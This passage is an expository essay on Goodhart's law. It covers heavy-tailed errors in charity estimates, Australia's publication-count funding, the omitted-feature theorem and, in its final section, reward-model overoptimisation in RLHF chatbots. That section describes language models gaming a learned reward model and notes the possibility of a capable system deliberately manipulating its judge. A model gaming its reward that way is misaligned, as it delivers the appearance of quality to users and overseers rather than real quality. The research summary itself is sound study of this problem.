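| Has a ceiling | Exponential | Rises, then stays level, above average |
| Has a ceiling | Power law | Rises, then falls back to average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |
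| Has a long tail of bad options | Heaviest-tailed for the worst options | Eventually falls without limit |

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and adds the term "benign" for cases like the fourth row, where the goal has the heavier tail and selection remains useful.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough stopping rule for cases where the good has a ceiling and the measurement error follows a power law. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not carry over to other distributions. When the researchers gave the good a power-law tail as well, with an error 1/256 as large as the variation in the good, selection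 became counterproductive only at around the top one in four million.

Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the error depends on the true good. The simplest case is when bad options are overestimated. If the five inflated scores belong to charities worth between 1 and 2, perhaps because weak charities keep poor records or have more reason to exaggerate, the top-ranked charity is worth about 1.5, far below the average of 5.5. The last row of the table is a subtler case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the good. No group of options is overestimated on average, but the errors for the worst options have the heaviest tails, so these options make up a growing share of the highest scores as the scores rise.

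When the size of the error depends on true worth, selection can go wrong even if errors are light-tailed and the best options are measured accurately. In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa describes a case in which true worth follows a bell curve. Options within one standard deviation of average have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. The highest estimates then belong mostly to ordinary options with large positive errors, because these are far more common than options whose true worth is that high. As selection becomes stricter, the average worth of the selected options approaches one standard deviation above the mean (the comment mistakenly says zero). If every option had errors with this same spread, that average would rise without limit, so removing the errors from the best options makes the selection worse.

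Some kinds of dependence between error and true worth help. The deworming errors multiplied the programme's benefit, and an error that multiplies raises a good charity's estimate by more than a bad one's. Suppose the five faulty estimates in the example are 100 times too high, rather than having an amount added to them. They still fill the top five places, but in the right order among themselves, and the top-ranked charity has an expected worth of 8.5. If the logarithms of true worth and the error factor follow independent bell curves, expected worth keeps rising with the estimate, even though some of the errors are enormous.

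GiveWell explains that most of its models multiply the size of a problem by the effect of a programme and divide by its cost. A mistake in one of these factors distorts the comparison between charities less than adding an unrelated number to the total would. But the size of the error varies between programmes, so a mediocre programme whose good is overestimated a hundredfold will still outrank an excellent one with an accurate estimate.

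### Which tail does a donor face?

Each estimate combines the good a charity does with the error in measuring it, and a list of estimates doesn't show how much each contributes. If a few charities score hundreds of times higher than the rest, they may really be that much better, or their estimates may be that wrong. Choosing the top-scoring charities works well if the differences are real, but badly if they come from error.

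Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, consider this problem for general-purpose AI systems. Nobody can write down exactly what the developers want, so nobody can measure how far the training objective departs from it or how heavy the tail of that error is. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful, so it needs a limit fixed on principle. They also think the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default, because the error can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves unconstrained.

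The first conclusion is more secure than the second. Not knowing the shape of the tail is not evidence that it is a bad one, and the results these conclusions rely on cover only particular families of distributions. If the true good has the heavier tail, a donor who refuses out of caution to fund the top-ranked charities gives up most of the good available.

Many people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the most effective ways of doing good, believe that charities are like this. A commenter on Neyman (2023), *How much do you believe your results?*, an essay on noisy trials, argued that the best programmes are orders of magnitude better than the average one, while experimental noise is light-tailed. The noise in a trial is averaged over many participants, so by the central limit theorem it approximately follows a bell curve. Ordinary noise would then hardly affect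 which programmes rank highest.

Neyman answered that the size of the noise is itself uncertain, since much of it comes from how researchers designed the trial and where they ran it. A mixture of bell curves of unknown width has a heavier tail than any one of them. The deworming case supports this answer, because enrolling more children in a trial would not have corrected a swapped pair of severity weights. The central limit theorem covers only sampling error, which probably doesn't produce the largest mistakes.

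Checking estimates is more informative than theorising about them, but it matters which ones a donor checks. In the example with 1,000 charities, a random audit of 100 would miss all five faulty estimates 59 per cent of the time. An audit of the top ten, which is in effect what GiveWell did, would find all five. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how to infer the tail from a sample in general, and point out that the available sample is often biased and that the error may not be independent of the goal. Inferring the tail is easier when researchers can generate as many cases as they like, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) could with language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

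Nick Beckstead, commenting on GiveWell's findings, said they had raised his estimate of the chance that another highly rated DCP2 figure was wrong by a factor of 100 through simple miscalculation from perhaps 3 per cent to 10 per cent. This is one person's guess, but if the true rate is close to it, errors could easily account for the top of the list. Beckstead still thought it a mistake to ignore the estimates, because a programme from the middle of the ranking was a better bet than one from the bottom. The worked example supports this view, since its list is an excellent guide except at the very top.

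Another commenter, Will Crouch, worried that GiveWell looks hard for reasons why a promising programme might be worse than it seems, but seldom for errors that make a programme look too bad. Auditing the top of a list has the same bias, because it removes overrated charities but doesn't find an excellent one that a misplaced decimal point has put at the bottom.

A second estimate from an independent source also helps if the donor combines the two sensibly. Averaging reduces the typical error, but as El-Mhamdi and Hoang note, an average is as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed component. The three estimates for treating intestinal worms were $3.41 per DALY from DCP2, $280 from another study, and $82.54 from Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer. Averaging the DALYs per dollar that each implies gives a cost of about $9.70 per DALY, because DCP2's faulty estimate dominates the average. The median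 is $82.54, close to GiveWell's own range. A median of three fails only if two of the estimates are badly wrong in the same direction, which is more likely when analysts borrow each other's inputs.

### What shrinking the estimates achieves

If the Bayesian correction for the optimiser's curse moves every estimate towards the prior by the same proportion, it doesn't change the ranking and leaves a few enormous errors at the top. In the example, the five charities with faulty estimates would have less absurd scores but still take the top five places.

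A donor can choose much better with a prior that includes a view about the tails. If the donor knows that no charity is worth more than 10, they can treat any score above 10 as a mistake, move down the list, and get a charity worth almost exactly 10. But if they think that one charity in a thousand is worth several hundred, they have to find out which of the high scores are real.

Neyman shows that correcting for noise can count against high scores. Suppose 2,000 health programmes are trialled, and their quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half. A donor who knows which trials are which should discount results by 50 per cent in the first group and 90 per cent in the second. The ten highest raw results would all come from the noisier group, but after the discount the top ten would almost certainly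 include none from it.

If the donor cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart, a higher score can imply lower expected quality. A score of 2.5 implies an expected quality of about 0.64, but a score of 4.5 implies only about 0.52, because it probably came from a noisy trial. Expected quality rises again at still higher scores. In a more realistic version, where the noise can take any positive value and is occasionally very large, expected quality peaks at a score of about 2.8, then falls and never rises again. A score of 2.8 puts the programme at roughly the 72nd percentile, so no trial result could persuade this donor that a programme belongs in the top quarter. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* suspects that the problem is worst when donors compare different causes, such as cash transfers and research on AI safety, because the reliability of the estimates differs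 so much.

GiveWell does something similar less formally. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that its researchers adjust a model's individual inputs before calculating the result. One trial found that deworming children raised their incomes as adults by 10 per cent. GiveWell cuts that effect by 87 per cent, to 1.3 per cent, because nobody has replicated it and it seems too large given the modest effects on things like years of schooling. It takes the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value, because it comes from several well-conducted trials that broadly agree. Because the adjustments differ between programmes, they can change the ranking.

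Noah Haber, a prizewinner in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure instead, such as the 20th percentile of the plausible range. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertainty twice, since its inputs already include its scepticism. It also said that judging whether an effect on income is plausible is easier than judging a final cost-effectiveness figure. The 2011 episode supports this second point. A cost of $3.41 per DALY was surprising but not obviously impossible, but it relied on the assumption that more than a fifth of Latin American children had an impairment about half as bad as death, which was clearly absurd.

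GiveWell admits that it does not know whether its adjustments make its estimates more accurate. To find out, it would have to compare the adjusted estimates with true values, and nobody observes the true effect of deworming on income. Cutting the estimated income benefit by 60 per cent would be about as easy to defend as cutting it by 87 per cent, yet the resulting estimate would be three times as large. Adjusting the inputs also cannot make up for something important that a model leaves out, so GiveWell supplements its models with expert opinion and the track records of the organisations it funds.

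## Paying universities for publications

In the 1990s Australia began to pay its universities partly by the number of papers they published, and researchers still disagree about whether the quality of Australian research suffered. A publication count can be accurate without measuring the quality of the papers. Quality is then an omitted feature, something that matters to the true good but is not part of the proxy. GiveWell could correct the deworming estimate because it contained mistakes, but a publication count omits quality even when it contains no mistakes.

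### The Australian formula

The Australian government gave its universities block grants, of which about 5 per cent was for research. From the early 1990s it divided this part by a formula, based at first only on the money that universities raised from outside. In 1995 it added graduate students and publications to the formula. *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (Butler, 2004) reports that in 1996 the main fund, the Research Quantum, distributed A$218.6 million, an eighth of it by publications, a share that later fell to a tenth. A book came to count as five units, and a book chapter, refereed journal article or refereed conference paper as one, so an article in *Nature* earned as much as one in a journal that hardly anyone cited.

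One unit brought a university A$761 in 1996 and A$1,089 in 2000. By 2002 the government was distributing far more of its research money through such formulas, and a unit was worth A$3,307. Butler (2003) notes in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it. The incentive could therefore reach the people who wrote the papers.

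To see where the extra papers were published, Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index database into four groups by average citations per paper. She then calculated what share of each group's papers came from Australian universities. These shares changed as follows:

| Journals, by citations per paper | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
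| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler checked several other explanations. New universities had joined the sector but accounted for less than a third of the extra output. Staff numbers were rising no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO, none of which the formula covered, showed no turning point around 1990. But the response varied within the universities. In the physical sciences, their share of papers in the top quarter of journals rose by 42 per cent, and at James Cook University output grew fastest in the top quarter of journals.

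A 1999 ministerial discussion paper said the payments had probably "stimulated an increased volume of publication at the expense of quality", and proposed to drop them. Vice-chancellors objected. More than half of the universities were getting above the nominal 10 per cent of their Research Quantum money from publications, and one over 40 per cent. The government kept paying for publications, and from 2001 it nearly trebled the sum it distributed by formula.

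### Did quality fall?

The more serious charge is that Australian research got worse. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), reported that the country's share of papers in the index had grown by 25 per cent in a decade, while their citation impact had declined relative to other countries'. On that measure, Australia fell from sixth among 11 developed countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. Butler attributed this to a growing culture of evaluation, in which funding depended on publication counts both between universities and within them.

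Universities first reported their publications to the government's collection in 1993, and the payments began in 1995, so the payment formula cannot have caused a drop that had already happened by 1993. A wider culture of evaluation might have caused it, since some universities had begun to manage research more actively in the late 1980s. But nobody can say exactly when such a culture began, so that explanation is much harder to test.

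Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with longer time series and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that both Australia's share of output and the quality of its research had risen after the reforms, and that even a reconstruction of Butler's data showed little sign of a decline. They concluded that if paying for output affects quality at all, the effect is positive. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked why they differed.

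Some of the disagreement could come from the difference between a total and an average. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country publishes 100 papers in each quarter of the journals, and that papers in the four quarters, from top to bottom, receive 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations each. If the numbers of papers grow by the percentages in the right-hand column above, total citations rise from 1,500 to 1,994, while the average per paper falls from 3.75 to 3.33. Whether research has improved depends on whether the true good is the total or the average. Some people who saw Butler's figures called them good news, because Australia was publishing more in the best journals too. Butler answered that the government had designed the formula to reward quality but had ended up rewarding quantity. The difference between total and average cannot explain the whole disagreement, because van den Besselaar and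 colleagues hold that quality itself went up.

*Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, a review of research on science policy, supports neither side. To establish that one thing caused another, researchers must show at least that the cause came first, that the two vary together and that nothing else explains both. Universities can anticipate an incentive, and it reaches departments at different speeds, so nobody can date when its influence began. Neither study systematically ruled out other causes. Several commentators had already made this objection in 2017, in reply to the re-analysis.

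Norway also paid universities for publications, but paid more for papers in a higher tier of outlets. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models and research evaluation, summarises a study in which Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch found neither a fall in impact nor a shift to lesser journals. This is what we would expect if Australia's scheme did damage because it left out quality. But the three researchers later explained that they had not meant to make a causal claim, and if van den Besselaar and colleagues are right, there was no damage in Australia.

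It is not even certain that such payments increase output. From 1989, Spain paid researchers salary bonuses for articles in prestigious journals, and its output grew quickly. Butler cites this growth in support of her argument, but Osuna and colleagues (2011) later compared the participants with a control group and argued that the growth could not be attributed to the bonuses.

The oddest cases are the most persuasive. *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?* discusses studies that reported a strong increase in the Czech Republic in books that met the minimum criteria of the national evaluation system, with universities and departments publishing their own academics' work. These studies did not rule out other explanations either, but it is hard to think of one. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that researchers produce more of whatever a formula counts, particularly when it takes little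 effort to produce. It does not establish that a country's research gets worse as a result.

### Why an omitted feature ends at its minimum

If people pursue a proxy far enough, there is a mathematical reason to expect a feature it omits to suffer. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published the central theorem in 2020, writing about AI systems that receive an incomplete statement of what people want. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth restates the proof, criticises the conclusion drawn from it and applies the model to other cases, including a university department that maximises its publication count.

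In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a numerical value and a lowest possible level. True utility, the model's name for the true good, depends on all the features. The proxy depends on only some of them and increases with each one it includes. Raising any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources, so only some states are feasible. Somebody then moves through the feasible states towards the highest possible proxy score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level there.

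Suppose, for contradiction, that the process has settled on a state with the highest possible proxy score while one omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature a little would free some resources without changing the proxy score. Using those resources on a feature that the proxy includes would raise the score, so the original score was not the highest possible.

In Neth's example, the department has limited time, and its publication count does not measure how significant or original a paper is. At first the department may work harder. Later it gains more by giving up the slow work that makes papers significant and submitting many variations on one paper to journals. It can keep raising its count as long as it has any such work left to give up.

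When a department is paid by the number of its publications, its research becomes less significant, because it spends time producing more papers that it could have spent on more significant work. By contrast, a basketball coach who recruits by height neglects skill but doesn't make any candidate less skilled.

An earlier correlation between the proxy and the true good gives no protection, because the theorem still applies if true utility depends only on a feature the proxy omits. Good departments may once have published more because they had more to report, but that correlation can disappear once people move resources from one feature to the other.

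Neth illustrates the theorem with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. The following is one possible route from three units of each feature to the highest proxy score.

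| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first step uses up spare resources and leaves beauty unchanged, so true utility rises along with the proxy. After that, each gain in happiness requires giving up some beauty, at a worsening rate. Giving up the last two units of beauty adds only a quarter of a unit of happiness. The proxy rises at every step, so somebody who looked only at it would see nothing wrong.

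The theorem describes the eventual outcome of optimisation, but not when true utility will start to fall or how quickly. This limits what it can explain about Australia, whose universities in the 1990s were far from that outcome. Publications determined only about a tenth of the formula. Most of it depended on research income, and the national research councils awarded their grants by peer review. Academics also wanted promotion and the respect of their colleagues. Because only refereed articles counted, referees kept quality from falling to nothing. Under these conditions, neither a decline nor an improvement in quality would confirm or contradict the theorem.

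### When the minimum is worse than the start

Minimising a feature that the proxy omits is harmful only if the feature matters enough. Suppose the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Spending the whole budget on *y* then maximises true utility, so leaving *x* out of the proxy does no harm. Distinguishing this case from the harmful ones requires a further condition.

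Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded when the features' minimum levels are ignored. Roughly, nobody can keep lowering one feature forever, use the freed resources to raise others and still keep true utility above the chosen level. The case just described violates Compactness, because lowering *x* by one unit always allows *y* to rise by one unit, which adds twice as much true utility as the lost unit of *x* provided.

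The two researchers proved that Compactness holds exactly when every proxy can cause unlimited harm. This means that for any level of true utility, however bad, the proxy omits some feature such that, if the feature's minimum is low enough, pursuing the proxy eventually pushes true utility to that level or below and keeps it there.

Neth argues that this condition is in one way too weak, because it implies harm only if the omitted feature can fall far enough, and perhaps it can't. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −10, pursuing happiness alone would end with a true utility of about −5.7. But beauty can't fall below zero, so somebody who starts with two units of each, for a total of 4, ends at 4.25 and is slightly better off.

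Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. If true utility cannot fall below some level, then every feasible state is at least that good. The set of feasible states is unbounded, since lowering a feature always saves resources. Yet proxies can fail even when utility has a minimum. Neth passes *x* + *y* through an S-shaped function that squeezes every total into the range between 0 and 1. The best state then has a utility of 0.999, the starting point with three units of each has 0.998, and the state with the most happiness has 0.986. Compactness no longer holds, but optimising the proxy still leads from the starting point to a worse state.

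This second objection seems decisive against Compactness as a general account of when proxies fail, because the squeezing changes the numbers attached to the states but not their order. Compactness may still be the right condition for the narrower question of when the harm can be unlimited, since it can't be if utility has a worst value.

Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Pursuing the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot lead to any of these states. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would be unlikely to give nothing to all the people the proxy ignores. Pursuing the proxy may still be worthwhile, however, if it leads to a better state than the present one.

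Actual Balance, the stronger condition, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves things worse than before. With three units each of happiness and beauty, Actual Balance holds, because the best feasible state without beauty is worth 4.25 and the present state is worth 6. With two units of each it fails, because the present state is worth only 4. The same proxy with the same budget can therefore harm a society that is already doing well and slightly help one that is not.

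For a university department, Actual Balance means that if its papers had no significance, no number of them would make it as successful as it is today. This is easy to accept for significance but harder for, say, elegant prose. Neth supports the general assumption with Chesterton's fence, the maxim that people should not remove a fence until they know why it was put up. This argument is weaker where present arrangements are poor, since a department that publishes almost nothing might gain a good deal even from payment based on a crude count of papers.

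The conditions also differ in how much they require of the true good. Compactness depends on the sizes of the differences in utility between states, but not on the unit or zero point of the utility scale. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Actual Balance needs a ranking of states, though Neth adds that it need not cover every pair. This makes Actual Balance more useful than Minimal Balance when the good is underdetermined. People who cannot agree on what the best possible university would be like may well agree that a university whose research is all worthless is worse than the one they have. They would still have to compare today's university with some strange alternatives, such as one that publishes a million worthless papers a year, but most people would probably agree on that comparison.

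Two measures of loss correspond to the two conditions. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state with the highest proxy score. In the example, this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40 using unrounded figures. Actual proxy loss uses the present state instead of the best one. It is 1.75 for someone who starts with three units of each feature and −0.25, which is a gain, for someone who starts with two.

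Ideal proxy loss is also the most utility worth giving up to pursue the true good directly. If finding out and measuring what really matters takes less than 2.40 units of utility, doing so is better than maximising the proxy. Governments face a similar choice between counting papers and asking experts to read them. Butler points out that peer review takes up the time of senior researchers, who can spare only so much before their own work suffers. Neth's comparison assumes that the proxy is fully maximised, and stopping earlier or switching to another proxy may reduce the loss.

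### Wrong weights and missing ones

A proxy that includes every feature that matters but weights them wrongly usually loses much less utility than one that leaves a feature out. In the earlier example, happiness and beauty count equally. If a proxy weights happiness at 60 per cent and beauty at 40 per cent, the state with the highest score has 3.58 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, for a true utility of 6.58. The loss is about 0.06, compared with 2.40 for a proxy without beauty.

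The contrast is starker if utility is logarithmic, so that doubling the spending on a good always adds the same amount of utility. Suppose that somebody divides a fixed budget between two goods, spending a share *f*₁ on the first and *f*₂ on the second, and that true utility is

0.6 × ln *f*₁ + 0.4 × ln *f*₂.

The best plan is to spend in proportion to the weights, 60 per cent on the first good and 40 per cent on the second. Somebody who believes the weights are *v*₁ and *v*₂, which also add up to 1, will spend in those proportions instead and lose

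0.6 × ln(0.6/*v*₁) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/*v*₂).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. Because utility is logarithmic, each loss is equivalent to cutting the whole budget by a certain percentage.

| Weight on the second good (correct: 0.4) | Loss of utility | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 27% |
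| 0.01 | 1.18 | 69% |
| 0.001 | 2.09 | 88% |
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% |

Near the best plan, moving a little money from one good to the other barely changes the total value, because the gain in one nearly offsets the loss in the other. Far from the best plan, each tenfold reduction in the weight lowers total value by roughly another 0.92, and this loss can grow without limit. A moderately wrong weight therefore does almost no harm, but a token weight can be nearly as bad as none.

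These results depend on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of a good is worth less, or costs more, than the last. Suppose true utility is 0.6 times the spending on the first good plus 0.4 times the spending on the second. The best plan puts the whole budget into the first good, so optimising a proxy that omits the second loses nothing. Optimising a proxy that includes both, but with weights of 0.49 and 0.51, puts the whole budget into the second good and loses a third of the attainable utility.

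Research is probably closer to the logarithmic case. If its value is roughly the number of papers multiplied by their average significance, then the logarithm of that value is a sum of two logarithms, and a country gets nothing from papers with no significance, however many it publishes. On this view, the Australian formula gave significance a weight of zero, though other incentives in the system gave it some. Norway's two tiers gave it a weight that was surely inaccurate, but that matters much less than giving it none. The tiers rank outlets rather than individual papers, so they still omit whatever makes one paper better than another in the same journal.

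## Training chatbots on a learned score of human approval

Unlike officials counting publications, chatbot developers can't write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. They instead collect people's judgements of answers and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which serves as the proxy, and developers then change the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Because a chatbot can produce an almost unlimited variety of answers, this process can search for high scores much harder than a coach choosing among players or a donor choosing among charities.

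### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) summarise the usual procedure in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A language model, which is a network trained to predict text, writes two answers to the same prompt, and a worker following the developer's guidelines marks the better one. The developer collects many such comparisons and uses them to train a language model to output a score for an answer instead of predicting the next word.

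The scores have a definite meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 per cent. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the worker's choice. This loss is 0.13 if the network scored the preferred answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below, in which case the network changes much more.

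The developer can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score, but the chatbot does not change. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure, from comparisons to adjusted chatbot, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

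A reward model has learned from answers of the kind the original chatbot writes, and may be badly wrong about very different ones. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, so that training maximises

average score − *λ* × *D*,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that measured the loss from spending a budget by the wrong weights. If the original chatbot gives answer *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) and the trained one gives it with probability *P*(*x*), *D* is the sum of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over all answers. A chatbot that always gives an answer it used to give one time in 100 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. For an answer it used to give one time in a million, the figure is 13.8.

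This objective has an exact solution. The ideal trained chatbot multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/*λ*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With *λ* = 1, an answer that scores two points higher than a rival becomes 7.4 times as likely, relative to that rival, as it was before training. With *λ* = 0.5 the factor is 55, so a weaker penalty means more optimisation pressure.

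### The gold-judge experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this pressure increases in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

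At first both scores rose. Later the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which is overoptimisation. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, two simple formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

*α* describes the initial improvement and *β* the strength of the decline. The researchers chose the first formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

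For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows very slowly with *n*. With made-up coefficients of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the formula gives the following gains.

| Answers compared (*n*) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 1.02 |

With best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at around 1,400 answers, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, because each step starts from the chatbot that the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed more divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gain, so a given divergence represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

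With larger reward models, gold scores peaked higher and declined less, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially.

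Enlarging the chatbot had less effect than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. But their gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between the learned score and the gold score. The researchers compared only these two sizes, both small by current standards.

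At a given divergence, the KL penalty let the chatbot reach a higher proxy score but did not improve the gold score. In these experiments, the penalty helped about as much as stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training algorithm's detailed settings.

Gao and colleagues interpret the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy but never fall, as with height and basketball ability. They attribute part of the early gap to this regressional effect, and most of the later fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart,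 because their chatbots were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

The curves also suggest why developers collect fresh comparisons as training proceeds. If the coefficients stay the same in each round, splitting a total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by *βd* ln *k*. This reduces the extremal part of the loss but does not change the regressional part.

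The experiment depends on using a large reward model as the gold judge, but that model's scores can differ from what people want. Workers also sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they asked for. The curves measure the gap between a small reward model and the large one, but not the further gap between the large model's scores and how good the answers are.

### How much optimisation the data can support

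Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model to inspect or replace. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

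Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the developer has *M* comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *K* is the largest KL divergence allowed, the average improvement over the original chatbot cannot exceed

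*σ* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

The first limit comes from the divergence and the second from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and only a share *p* of those are relevant. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so it has no reason to think they are better or worse than average. The chatbot can therefore do no better than give the best of the relevant answers, so the second limit contains the same square root of a logarithm as the highest score among *n* basketball candidates.

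Extra data therefore help only a little. If *p* is 1 per cent, 100,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and 10 million allow 4.9. The formula also implies that the allowed divergence should rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A hundred times as much data justifies raising *K* by about 4.6, and raising it faster risks overoptimisation.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the value of *n*, up to 8,192, at which best-of-*n* sampling produced the highest gold score. With error-free labels, the predicted square root of ln *M* explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong. The data clearly rule out growth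 in proportion to *M* or its square root, but a plain logarithm fits almost as well as the predicted formula, and slightly better for the smallest reward model when the labels were noisy.

The theory explains why improvement stops, but not why the gold score then falls. In the construction that comes close to the limit, each answer's score is the best estimate the data allow, like the Bayesian estimates recommended for the optimiser's curse. Choosing by such estimates is never harmful on average, however large *K* is. The decline must therefore come from errors that real reward models make and a best estimate would not.

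The rule for setting *K* describes only how *K* should grow with the data, so it does not contradict Maier and colleagues' argument that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Aouad and colleagues had to consult the gold judge to find the actual peaks, and a developer who had a perfect judge would not need a proxy.

### When a KL penalty fails

When errors are heavy-tailed, choosing the charities with the highest estimates can be no better than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that errors of this kind can also make a KL penalty ineffective, because a chatbot can raise its average score enormously by very rarely giving an answer with an extremely high score.

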